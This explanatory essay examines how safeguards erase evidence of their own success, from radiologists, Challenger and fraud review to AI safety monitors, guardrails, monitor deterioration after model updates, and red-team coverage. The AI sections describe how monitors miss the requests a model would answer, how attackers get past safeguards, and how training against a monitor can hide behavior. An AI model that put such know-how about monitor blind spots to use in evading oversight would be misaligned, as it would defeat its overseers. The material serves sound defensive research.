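Experts also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the ordinary work of an urban hospital, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since a false alarm in the later session didn't send a healthy woman for more tests.

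Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar test of airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners found a larger share of them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined.

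The frequency of each kind of target also matters. Players of a mobile game about airport security looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like, so this gap may exaggerate the effect of prevalence. Still, it suggests that a safeguard that makes one kind of violation rare could make reviewers worse at spotting that kind, even if they still find many others.

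The published experiments probably overstate the size of the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. They had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because those studies had not reported enough data.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms. Seeded tests, in which screeners see artificial threats among real bags, rely on a similar idea.

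### Finding violations where there were none before

When examples of a category become rare, people can start to include things they previously left out. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. The researchers then reduced this share in steps to 6% for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing equal numbers from both ends didn't change their answers.

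The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students started to see milder faces as threats. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow proposed studies. One borderline proposal involved giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

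The change appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and even when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly instead of gradually. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to judge each color the same way throughout, and offered some of those students a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. By the paper's statistical measure, the change was about 27% larger with the instruction alone than with no instruction, and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus.

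Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and they don't think it is always a mistake. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't treat jaywalking as assault just because assaults have become rare.

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe as a leading account. It holds that people judge a thing partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the examples they have seen. If *R* is the position, *F* is the share of examples that rank lower and *w* is the weight on position, the judgment is

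$$J=wR+(1-w)F$$

Suppose a person gives *R* and *F* equal weight and calls a dot blue if *J* is above 0.5. A dot 40% of the way from the purplest to the bluest has an *R* of 0.40. If dots are spread evenly over the range, *F* and *J* are also 0.40, so the person says the dot isn't blue. If only 6% of dots come from the blue half, about 75% of all dots are more purple than this one, so *F* rises to about 0.75, *J* rises to 0.58, and the person calls the same dot blue.

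The theory also predicts that people's judgments will be steadier if they see a few examples that are more extreme, because any given dot will then lie further from the blue end of the range. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this in 2022 and found that such examples of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect.

Concept change may not happen in every kind of judgment. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies by Devine and colleagues in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical theory wouldn't predict. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a category that became rare. Nearly everything the network assigned to that category belonged there, but it found only 61% of the category's members, the opposite of what people did with the dots. This is weak evidence against concept change in people because the network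 had learned from correct answers, which the students never received.

### When to expect each mistake

Feedback on whether their answers are right seems to explain much of the difference in how people respond. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with and without feedback after each answer, and analyzed 51 people's answers. When blue dots became rare, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, while people who didn't called more of them blue.

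Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "not blue" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and correct for it. With feedback, people learn that blue dots are rare and that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished a round with feedback still didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped.

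Feedback also matters in searches, but the results vary. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in 80% or 20% of displays. When the T was rare, people missed it more often with feedback, but without feedback they didn't reliably miss it more and instead raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every answer increased the rise in people's threshold for reporting a target by about one standard deviation. Since the average rise was 1.8, people without feedback probably still became stricter in most searches. Targets were also rarer in most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined, at 2–5% compared with Cox's 20%.

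Concept change also seems weaker in realistic work. Caruso and colleagues report that when experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells, feedback made both groups stricter, but neither group's threshold changed significantly without it.

Reviewers of a suppressed behavior may therefore make both mistakes. They are likely to miss a serious violation when they have to search for it among many harmless cases and know from experience that it is rare. They are also likely to count a trivial case as a violation when it is in plain view, the definition is vague, and nobody tells them whether they were right. For example, a fraud analyst could overlook a stolen-card payment in a long list, then open a slightly unusual payment and find it alarming.

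Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter cuts the serious violations reaching a review team from 1,000 a month to 100. The team used to catch 90% of them and now catches 70%. It also sees 1,000 borderline cases a month, of which it used to count 10% as violations and now counts 40%.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations that occurred | 1,000 | 100 |
| Serious violations recorded | 900 | 70 |
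| Borderline cases recorded as violations | 100 | 400 |
| Total recorded | 1,000 | 470 |

Serious violations have fallen by 90%, but the recorded total has fallen by only 53% because reviewers now count more minor cases as violations. This wider category hides how well the safeguard has worked, so managers may keep it or make it stricter for the wrong reason. Missed violations, by contrast, make the remaining danger look smaller and can help erase the evidence for keeping the safeguard. Counting serious and minor cases separately would help, but only if reviewers keep the same definition of serious.

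Real reviewers also seldom receive the complete feedback that Lyu and colleagues gave their volunteers. A customer complains about a wrongly blocked payment, but an analyst who approves a fraudulent one may never learn of the mistake. Vermeer and colleagues found the same imbalance among people who write network security rules. Feedback mostly about false alarms could make reviewers even stricter about what they report. However, Lyu and colleagues note that researchers still need to test incomplete and delayed feedback.

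### Near misses that feel like successes

The people who manage a safeguard also have to interpret near misses, events in which chance helped prevent a failure. A near miss can make people more careful by showing them how a failure could happen, but it can also reassure them because it ends well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that it survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one whose mission failed. An organization that rates people this way rewards luck, much as voters may reward disaster relief more than prevention.

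In further experiments, participants decided whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Everyone received the same information about how likely the rover was to fail, but those who also learned that earlier drives through such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses encourage people to take chances by reducing the risk they feel, as distinct from the risk they would calculate.

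Some of this change could be reasonable. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of a storm wrecking the rover is either 10% or 40%, and considers the two equally likely. Three safe drives through storms should raise the driver's confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 77%. But if the driver already knows the chance is 40%, three safe drives shouldn't change that estimate.

A near miss can also leave evidence of danger. If the rover arrives with a cracked wheel, the driver has learned that the storm can damage it and should probably be more worried than before. Someone who records only that the rover arrived will draw the wrong conclusion.

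### Trimming safety margins before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets that cold morning, letting hot gas escape. The previous 24 shuttle flights had all returned safely, although engineers had found damaged O-rings after some of them.

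In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), Starbuck and Milliken explain how such successes can lead to an accident. Engineers can't know exactly how much protection a complicated machine needs, so they build in a safety margin. After repeated successes, they and their managers conclude that some of the margin is unnecessary and trim it to save money, time or weight. If nothing goes wrong, the trimming looks justified and they trim more, until something fails and they learn where the limit was.

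NASA, for example, made the boosters' steel casings thinner so that the shuttle could carry more. Such changes can be reasonable, since an organization that never trimmed anything would end up like the merchant with 193 fraud rules, keeping protection it didn't need. They are dangerous because flights with ample margin and flights with almost none can both land safely, so nobody can tell from a record of landings how much margin is left.

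Twenty-four safe flights were also weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79%. The record was nearly as likely under their estimate as under the managers', so it gave almost no reason to believe the managers instead. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 38%.

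The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When engineers found O-ring damage that the design didn't allow for, they investigated and concluded that the joint would still seal. They then accepted that amount of damage and judged later damage against it instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures at each step without knowingly gambling, and those procedures made the growing damage seem normal.

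Starbuck and Milliken emphasize how success led people to remove protection, a process close to an evidence-erasing loop. Vaughan emphasizes how people explained away danger signs they had seen and recorded. Better records would help with the first problem, but people who have decided that some damage is normal could record it carefully and still launch. Both processes may have occurred at NASA, since each safe landing also made it easier to believe the damage was harmless.

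Vaughan's account may also have a parallel in the dot experiments. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, students called fewer borderline dots blue. O-ring damage became more common in the two years before the accident, which could have made each instance look less alarming. But students judging colors without feedback had much less information than NASA's engineers, so this effect is only a possible contributor.

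On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. Their evidence focused on flights with O-ring damage, and one of those had launched in warm weather. The link between cold and damage became clear only when the commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights. It found damage on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

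### Histories chosen because they ended badly

People study Challenger because it exploded, so it is a poor basis for estimating how dangerous it is to trim a safety margin. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organizations trim their safety margins after a run of successes, and every organization has a 1% chance of a serious accident whether it trims or not. We would expect ten accidents, nine of them at organizations that had trimmed. Someone who read only the accident reports might blame trimming, even though it had made no difference. To find out whether trimming raises the risk, researchers would need to compare accident rates between organizations that trimmed and organizations that didn't.

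Knowing that an accident happened also makes earlier warnings stand out. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company, warned in a memo that an O-ring failure could cost lives. The memo shows that the concern predated the accident, but not that managers should have been able to pick it out from other warnings about parts that went on to work. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 looks like the same process again, since NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle. But investigators examined that history because of an accident too.

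The evidence for a causal link is stronger than the number of accidents suggests, because investigators could trace how the joint failed and test how cold affects the rubber. This explains why a thin safety margin was dangerous that morning, but not how often organizations reduce their margins without harm. Dillon and Tinsley avoid selecting cases by outcome, because they chose which participants would hear about the near misses before anyone made a decision. Their experiments are good evidence that near misses can make people more willing to take risks, but a participant who loses an imaginary rover has much less at stake than a manager deciding whether to launch a crew.

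## AI monitors that learn from their own deployment

AI companies also employ people to review possible violations, but they can read only a tiny share of the conversations. Monitors do most of the checking. These are programs or models that watch an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flag or stop some of them. A monitor might check a request before a chatbot answers it, or halt an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) partway through a job. Developers often update a monitor using records from when it was already blocking things, so the cases it correctly blocked can be missing from the data needed to keep it accurate.

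### How developers build and update a monitor

To build a monitor, a developer usually trains a model on requests that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, so that it can give each new request a risk score. The monitor flags any request that scores above a threshold. The developer might choose this threshold by running the monitor on ordinary conversations and setting it so that only 1% of them are flagged.

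When real cases are much rarer than 1 in 100, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of other messages raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in every million. If the monitor caught 90 of those, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would find about one real case in every 112 alerts. People tend to miss things this rare, as baggage screeners do, and reviewers' mistakes at an AI company can become training labels.

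Once the monitor is running, blocking removes something at nearly every step:

| Step | What the developer has | What blocking removes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial examples | Labeled requests, some from past incidents | Nothing at first, but later versions may start from data that an older monitor filtered |
| Threshold | Scores for all requests | The outcomes of cases above the threshold, which would show the effect of raising it |
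| Logged traffic | Requests, answers and actions | Whatever would have followed a block, and requests from people who gave up |
| Human review | Verdicts on flagged cases | An outcome to check each verdict against |
| User reports | Complaints about mistakes | Reports of the harm that the monitor prevented |
| Retraining | Everything above | Completed examples of the violations that the monitor stops best |

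People who rephrase a blocked request can distort the log as much as people who give up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers who got ten tries could bypass AI models' safeguards about half the time. If every try had the same chance of success, that would be about 7% per try. A persistent attacker would therefore typically leave a string of blocked attempts followed by one success. The monitor would not have flagged that success, so someone who read only the alerts would think it had stopped every attack.

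### Stopping an agent before anyone knows the outcome

When a monitor stops an agent, nobody learns whether the run would have ended in harm, so agent monitors have a severe form of the selective-labels problem. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces rules for stopping a coding agent that seems likely to fail. The method avoids the problem by training only on runs that finished without intervention, each labeled by its outcome.

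A language model suggested events that might be warning signs, such as a tool error or a repeated action. The researchers expanded these into 5,356 yes-or-no conditions, and a program searched for combinations that separated failing runs from successful ones. The resulting monitor has seven rules built from ten conditions and fires at any step where at least one rule matches.

Successful runs contain errors too, so the system doesn't stop a run the first time the monitor fires. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes at every step:

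$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

*X*ₛ is 1 if the monitor fires at step *s* and 0 if it doesn't, *λ* is about 0.328, and *p* is 0.78. Each step multiplies the score by about 1.07 if the monitor fires and by about 0.77 if it doesn't. The system stops the run if the score reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps. One step where the monitor doesn't fire cancels about four where it does.

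The value of *p*, 78%, is halfway between two figures from the training runs. From step 50 on, the share of steps where the monitor had fired never rose above 68% in 31 of the 34 successful runs, and never fell below 88% in 59 of the 146 failing ones. If the monitor fires at 88% of steps, the score reaches 100 after about 190 steps, while at 68% it shrinks toward zero.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 other coding tasks, of which the agent could solve 22 without the monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and it reduced the text the model processed by about 34%. Because so few runs were successful, the true share of successful runs that the monitor stops could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

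The researchers could count those three mistakes because they also knew how each run ended without the monitor. A company using the monitor would know only the outcomes of the 88 runs that the monitor let finish, 19 of them successful. If the company retrained on those, the runs where the monitor fired most persistently would all be missing, and its rules could look useless. Counting every stopped run as a failure would preserve the rules but mislabel the three that would have succeeded, and the company couldn't detect the error from its records. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by freezing the monitor once it is in use, though a frozen monitor can't adapt if the agent starts failing in new ways.

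Letting these runs finish carried little risk because the worst result was a failed coding task. A developer who worries that an agent might leak or delete customers' data would have to let it finish in a simulation instead, but the agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

### A guardrail that depends on complaints

*LiSA* (Lifelong Safety Adaptation; Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of evidence, the mistakes that users report. The system is a guardrail, a monitor that allows or refuses each action. What is acceptable often depends on the workplace. For example, two coworkers may properly share routine information, but not a client's insurance details unless both need them. A developer can't list all such norms in advance, so LiSA tries to learn them from corrections.

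The language model that makes the decisions never changes. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns that day's reported mistakes into at most three general policies. The system also looks for groups of similar past cases in which some should have been allowed and others refused, and writes narrower rules for them. When a new case arrives, the system adds the most relevant policies and rules to the guardrail's instructions.

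A general policy based on one or two complaints could do a lot of damage if the complaints were wrong. LiSA therefore counts the reports that support each policy, *s*, and the reports that contradict it. From these it calculates a cautious estimate of the policy's reliability, a figure that the true reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding if every value was equally likely beforehand. With no contradictions, the estimate is

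$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

The guardrail uses a policy only if this estimate is at least 0.55. Four supporting reports give 0.549, just below the threshold, and five give 0.61. If one report contradicts the policy, about seven must support it.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy decisions and harmful agent requests. They simulated five to ten days of use with 50 or 60 cases a day, and after each day gave the system the correct answer for every case it had misjudged. They also reversed some of these corrections to see how much bad feedback would matter. The table gives F1, a score that reflects both missed violations and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect decisions.

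| System | All corrections right | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with no updates | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank, with general policies only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The reliability estimate accounts for much of LiSA's resistance to bad reports. With 20% of corrections reversed, removing the estimate lowered the score to 0.854. When all the corrections were right, the narrower rules mattered more, and removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

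If the reports stopped, LiSA would write no new policies, but the old ones would stay in force. This avoids a problem with retraining a model on data from a year with few incidents, which can make the model lose its basis for blocking a behavior. The risk with LiSA is that it would keep applying the same policies after the workplace or its dangers had changed.

LiSA's success also slows its response to new dangers. In the tests, feedback came only after mistakes, so a policy gained no support when it led to a correct decision. A policy that doesn't yet have enough support gains more only when people report more mistakes of the same kind. If a new kind of violation got through once a week and users reported a fifth of the cases, LiSA would need about 25 weeks to collect five consistent reports.

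Reports can also stop while the mistakes continue. In the simulation, the system received a correction every time it wrongly allowed or refused something. Real users are likely to complain when a guardrail refuses a reasonable request, but someone who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it, and a person whose private details an agent leaks may never find out. If most reports concern refusals, they will mostly produce policies that allow more. An operator could require stronger evidence for policies that loosen the guardrail than for those that tighten it. LiSA has a setting for this, but Kim and colleagues say they did not demonstrate that it reliably controls the balance. They also acknowledge that real reports may arrive late or contain systematic errors, unlike the random ones they tested.

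### What a monitor adds to a model that already refuses

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a monitor is usually a second layer of protection. If the chatbot would have refused a request anyway, flagging it prevents nothing. Ordinary recall, the share of all violations that a monitor catches, counts those flags as successes. The more useful figure is marginal recall, the share of violations missed by every other layer that a given monitor catches:

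$$\text{marginal recall}=\frac{\text{violations that only this monitor catches}}{\text{violations that every other layer misses}}$$

A log from normal use may not be enough to calculate it. If the monitor blocks a request before the chatbot receives it, the log won't show whether the chatbot would have refused. A developer can find out fairly easily by sending the request to a private copy of the chatbot, whereas the outcome of a stopped agent run is harder to obtain.

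Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 647 harmful requests from public test sets, each in three wordings with the same intent, on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sent each version eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the requests in one wording and 340 in another.

Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations. These are the results for the wording in which the model answered 340 requests:

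| Monitor | Flagged among the 307 requests the model refused | Flagged among the 340 it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The last column gives each monitor's marginal recall when the model's own refusals are the only other layer. The first four monitors read the request's text, and the last three read the model's internal activity while it processes the request. Every monitor was better at catching requests the model would have refused than requests it would not have refused, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

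Ordinary recall can hide how often a monitor misses the requests that the model would have answered. In the wording that the model refused most often, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 608 of 647 requests, or 94%. The model would have answered only 12 of the 647, and the monitor caught six of those. A developer who counted flags would credit the monitor with 608 successes, even though the model would have refused about 602 of those requests anyway.

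The monitors and the model seem to miss the same requests because they rely on the same feature of the wording as a sign of harm. When Karne artificially strengthened that feature inside Qwen3Guard without changing the text, the monitor flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. Karne tested only one monitor this way, so others may fail for additional reasons.

Shared weaknesses undermine the usual case for combining safeguards, which is that one layer can catch what another misses. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a monitor independently misses 10%, only 1% get through both. But if the monitor catches only 4% of the requests that the model answers, 9.6% get through. Adding more monitors helped little in Karne's tests. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another.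 All seven monitors together missed 184, because each had to use a stricter threshold to keep their combined false alarms at 1%.

A developer might reasonably remove a monitor with low marginal recall and spend the money on a better one. Removing a monitor merely because it makes few useful catches would be riskier. The model may already be refusing most of the requests the monitor would catch, in which case the monitor would matter much more if a later version refused less. Likewise, the inner of the company's two firewalls looked useless only while the outer one worked.

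Karne also tried to repair Qwen3Guard by training it on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. On separate test requests, this raised recall from 24% to 89% for those the model answered. However, the false alarm rate on harmless requests with alarming words rose from 0.4% to about 9%.

An obvious way to reduce such false alarms is to also train the monitor on harmless requests that look harmful. Karne added 1,350 of these to the training data for a simpler version of the repaired monitor, which used a single wording of each harmful request. False alarms on the alarming words fell from about 14% to 10%, but recall on requests the model answered fell from 42% to under 4%. A developer who measured only false alarms would have seen a modest improvement and missed the drop in recall.

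Most of these results come from single requests in English to one model. Karne found the same main pattern with a second model, but other models may refuse different requests.

### When the model changes and the monitor doesn't

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity can also stop working because someone updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple monitors of this kind on two small open models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or signs that the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in up to 12 ways without changing the monitors.

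Some of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. After quantization, only about 2% of monitors lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, the same measure that fell when hospitals' models were retrained in simulations. After fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, 43% to 54% lost that much. About one in seven fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable monitor, while none fell that low after quantization.

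Across all the updates, 57% of the tests of personal-information monitors showed a large drop, compared with 8% of those of refusal monitors. In a smaller set of tests, monitors for harmful requests deteriorated mainly after safety-related fine-tuning, so an update meant to make a model safer can damage them. Duan's figures don't show whether a damaged monitor would raise more or fewer alerts at its old threshold. If it raised fewer, the developer might take the decline as evidence that the safety update had worked.

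The updated models usually still contained the information the monitors needed. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the monitor on the updated model typically restored 98% of the lost accuracy. A less demanding repair was to run the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, work out how the internal activity had shifted, and convert the new activity back into the old form. In a test of 216 monitors, this fixed all 111 that needed repair. It requires no new examples of violations, which helps when blocking has left few to collect.

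Duan points out that people will not notice that a monitor has deteriorated and needs repair unless they measure it again, and recommends doing so after any fine-tuning. The study covered only two models, both much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the rates could be quite different in other models.

More generally, training a model against its monitor can remove the warning signs and leave the behavior.

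### OpenAI's plan to relax ChatGPT's restrictions

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would loosen some of ChatGPT's restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. OpenAI also planned to allow erotica for verified adults from about December.

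Another reason Altman gave in the same post, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes at greater length, was that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. This argument for correcting over-blocking can be sound even if the danger to other users has not fallen. Allowing erotica for adults also seems to be mainly a decision about what adults should be free to request.

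The claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem is closer to an evidence-erasing loop, because a safeguard's success becomes a reason to relax restrictions. But the claim could also mean that better-targeted protections had made the broad restrictions unnecessary. A shop can sensibly drop a crude fraud filter after installing a more accurate one.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI published figures on how well its newer protections worked. The company estimated that after it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% less common in conversations suggesting emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

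These figures measure how ChatGPT responded with the newer protections in place. They don't measure harm to users, or what would happen once OpenAI relaxed other restrictions. But OpenAI also estimated how often dangerous situations arose, rather than relying on an absence of incidents. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Like the courthouse guard's log of guns, these counts include dangerous situations that the safeguard handled well, so better responses from ChatGPT don't remove them from the record. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

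In the post, quoted in Defector's *Soon ChatGPT Will Be Able To Botch Math Problems And Encourage Self-Harm*, Altman had also promised a new version within a few weeks, with a personality closer to what people liked about GPT-4o. In November, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.1 in its system card. On deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the faster of the model's two versions did slightly worse than the October update of GPT-5 but better than the August one, while the version that reasons for longer improved on its predecessor. The slight decline can't be attributed to looser restrictions, because the models may differ in many other ways.

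During this period, OpenAI also made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard tests before each release. In January 2026, it began predicting which users were under 18 so that it could give them extra protection (Panzer, 2026). *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* also notes that seven lawsuits in 2025 accused ChatGPT of causing psychological harm. Lawsuits usually concern events from months earlier, so these are weak evidence of what the October announcement changed.

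OpenAI first said it was delaying the adult mode to focus on higher priorities, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026, it shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Because the feature had not launched, that part of the plan provides no evidence of what happens after a safeguard is removed.

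The OpenAI case and the four studies show parts of an evidence-erasing loop in AI monitoring, but none shows the full loop. Blocking removes outcomes from the record, monitors deteriorate unnoticed, and one company cited its success when it announced it would relax restrictions. A full case would also need evidence that people underestimated the danger because a safeguard had hidden it, and that harm increased after they weakened the safeguard.

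Such a case could easily go unrecognized. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on how well AI safeguards work in real use, partly because developers release new models so quickly that researchers have little time to study this. Developers may also change a model, its monitor and its rules within a few weeks of each other, which would make it hard to tell which change caused any increase in harm.

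## Red-team coverage after known failures are fixed

Developers can test an AI system's safeguards without waiting for real incidents by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Testers keep attacking even after real attackers have given up, so red-teaming can provide evidence that a record without incidents lacks. But once developers fix the failures that testers found, tests based on those failures stop revealing anything new.

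The missing figure in this case is coverage, the share of a system's possible failures that its tests would reveal.

### How a test suite reaches a perfect score

Suppose testers find 58 ways to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The developer saves each one as a test, which the chatbot passes if it refuses. At first the chatbot fails all 58, because the list includes only failures. The developer then retrains it and adjusts its filters until it passes every test. The score has risen from 0% to 100%, but if the developer fixed only the weaknesses on the list, a chatbot that started with 100 weaknesses still has 42, and one that started with 1,000 still has 942.

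The perfect score shows that the fixes work on the listed failures. The developer can check whether they also work on similar ones by keeping some of the failures out of the repair work. If the developer retrains the chatbot on 40 of the failures and it then passes 15 of the other 18, it has probably learned something general. If it passes only two, it has learned little beyond the 40 examples. But the same testers found all 58 failures, so even a good result on the 18 doesn't cover kinds of failure they never thought to look for.

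A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something it would normally refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths on this set, but the figures don't show how much work a skilled tester would need to find a new jailbreak.

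To measure whether fixes have made failures harder to find, a developer has to record effort as well as results. Suppose a team finds 20 new failures in 100 hours, the developer fixes them, and the team then finds 20 more in 400 hours. The second round found as many failures as the first but took four times as long. The defenses have probably improved, but the team may also have run out of ideas, in which case new testers could find failures as quickly as before.

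### Retiring old tests or keeping them

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score didn't show the limit of the model's ability. Jailbreak tests can saturate too, although a high score on them means that a model refuses more attacks, not that it is better at carrying them out.

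Old failures can return, which is an argument for keeping a saturated test rather than retiring it and spending the money on finding new failures. A regression test checks whether a later change has broken something that used to work. When Karne tried to reduce a monitor's false alarms, for example, the monitor stopped catching almost all the requests that the model would have answered. A developer who had kept those requests as tests would have noticed immediately. OpenAI uses regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra still resists jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods.

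A regression test that has passed for years may still be needed, like a firewall rule with no hits. It has fewer drawbacks than many safeguards, since it doesn't block payments or flood analysts with alerts. If the suite is too expensive to run every day, a developer can run it before each release.

Combining the results of old and new tests can hide new failures. If a system passes all 950 old tests but only 20 of 50 new ones, its overall score is 97%, even though it failed most of the tests that could have revealed something new. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this.

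### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of failures in a system if two teams search it independently.

Suppose team A finds 40 failures and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If team B is equally good at finding the failures that team A missed, its 30 must be about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. In general, if the teams find *n*_A and *n*_B failures and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

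$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has found. Their combined coverage is 58%.

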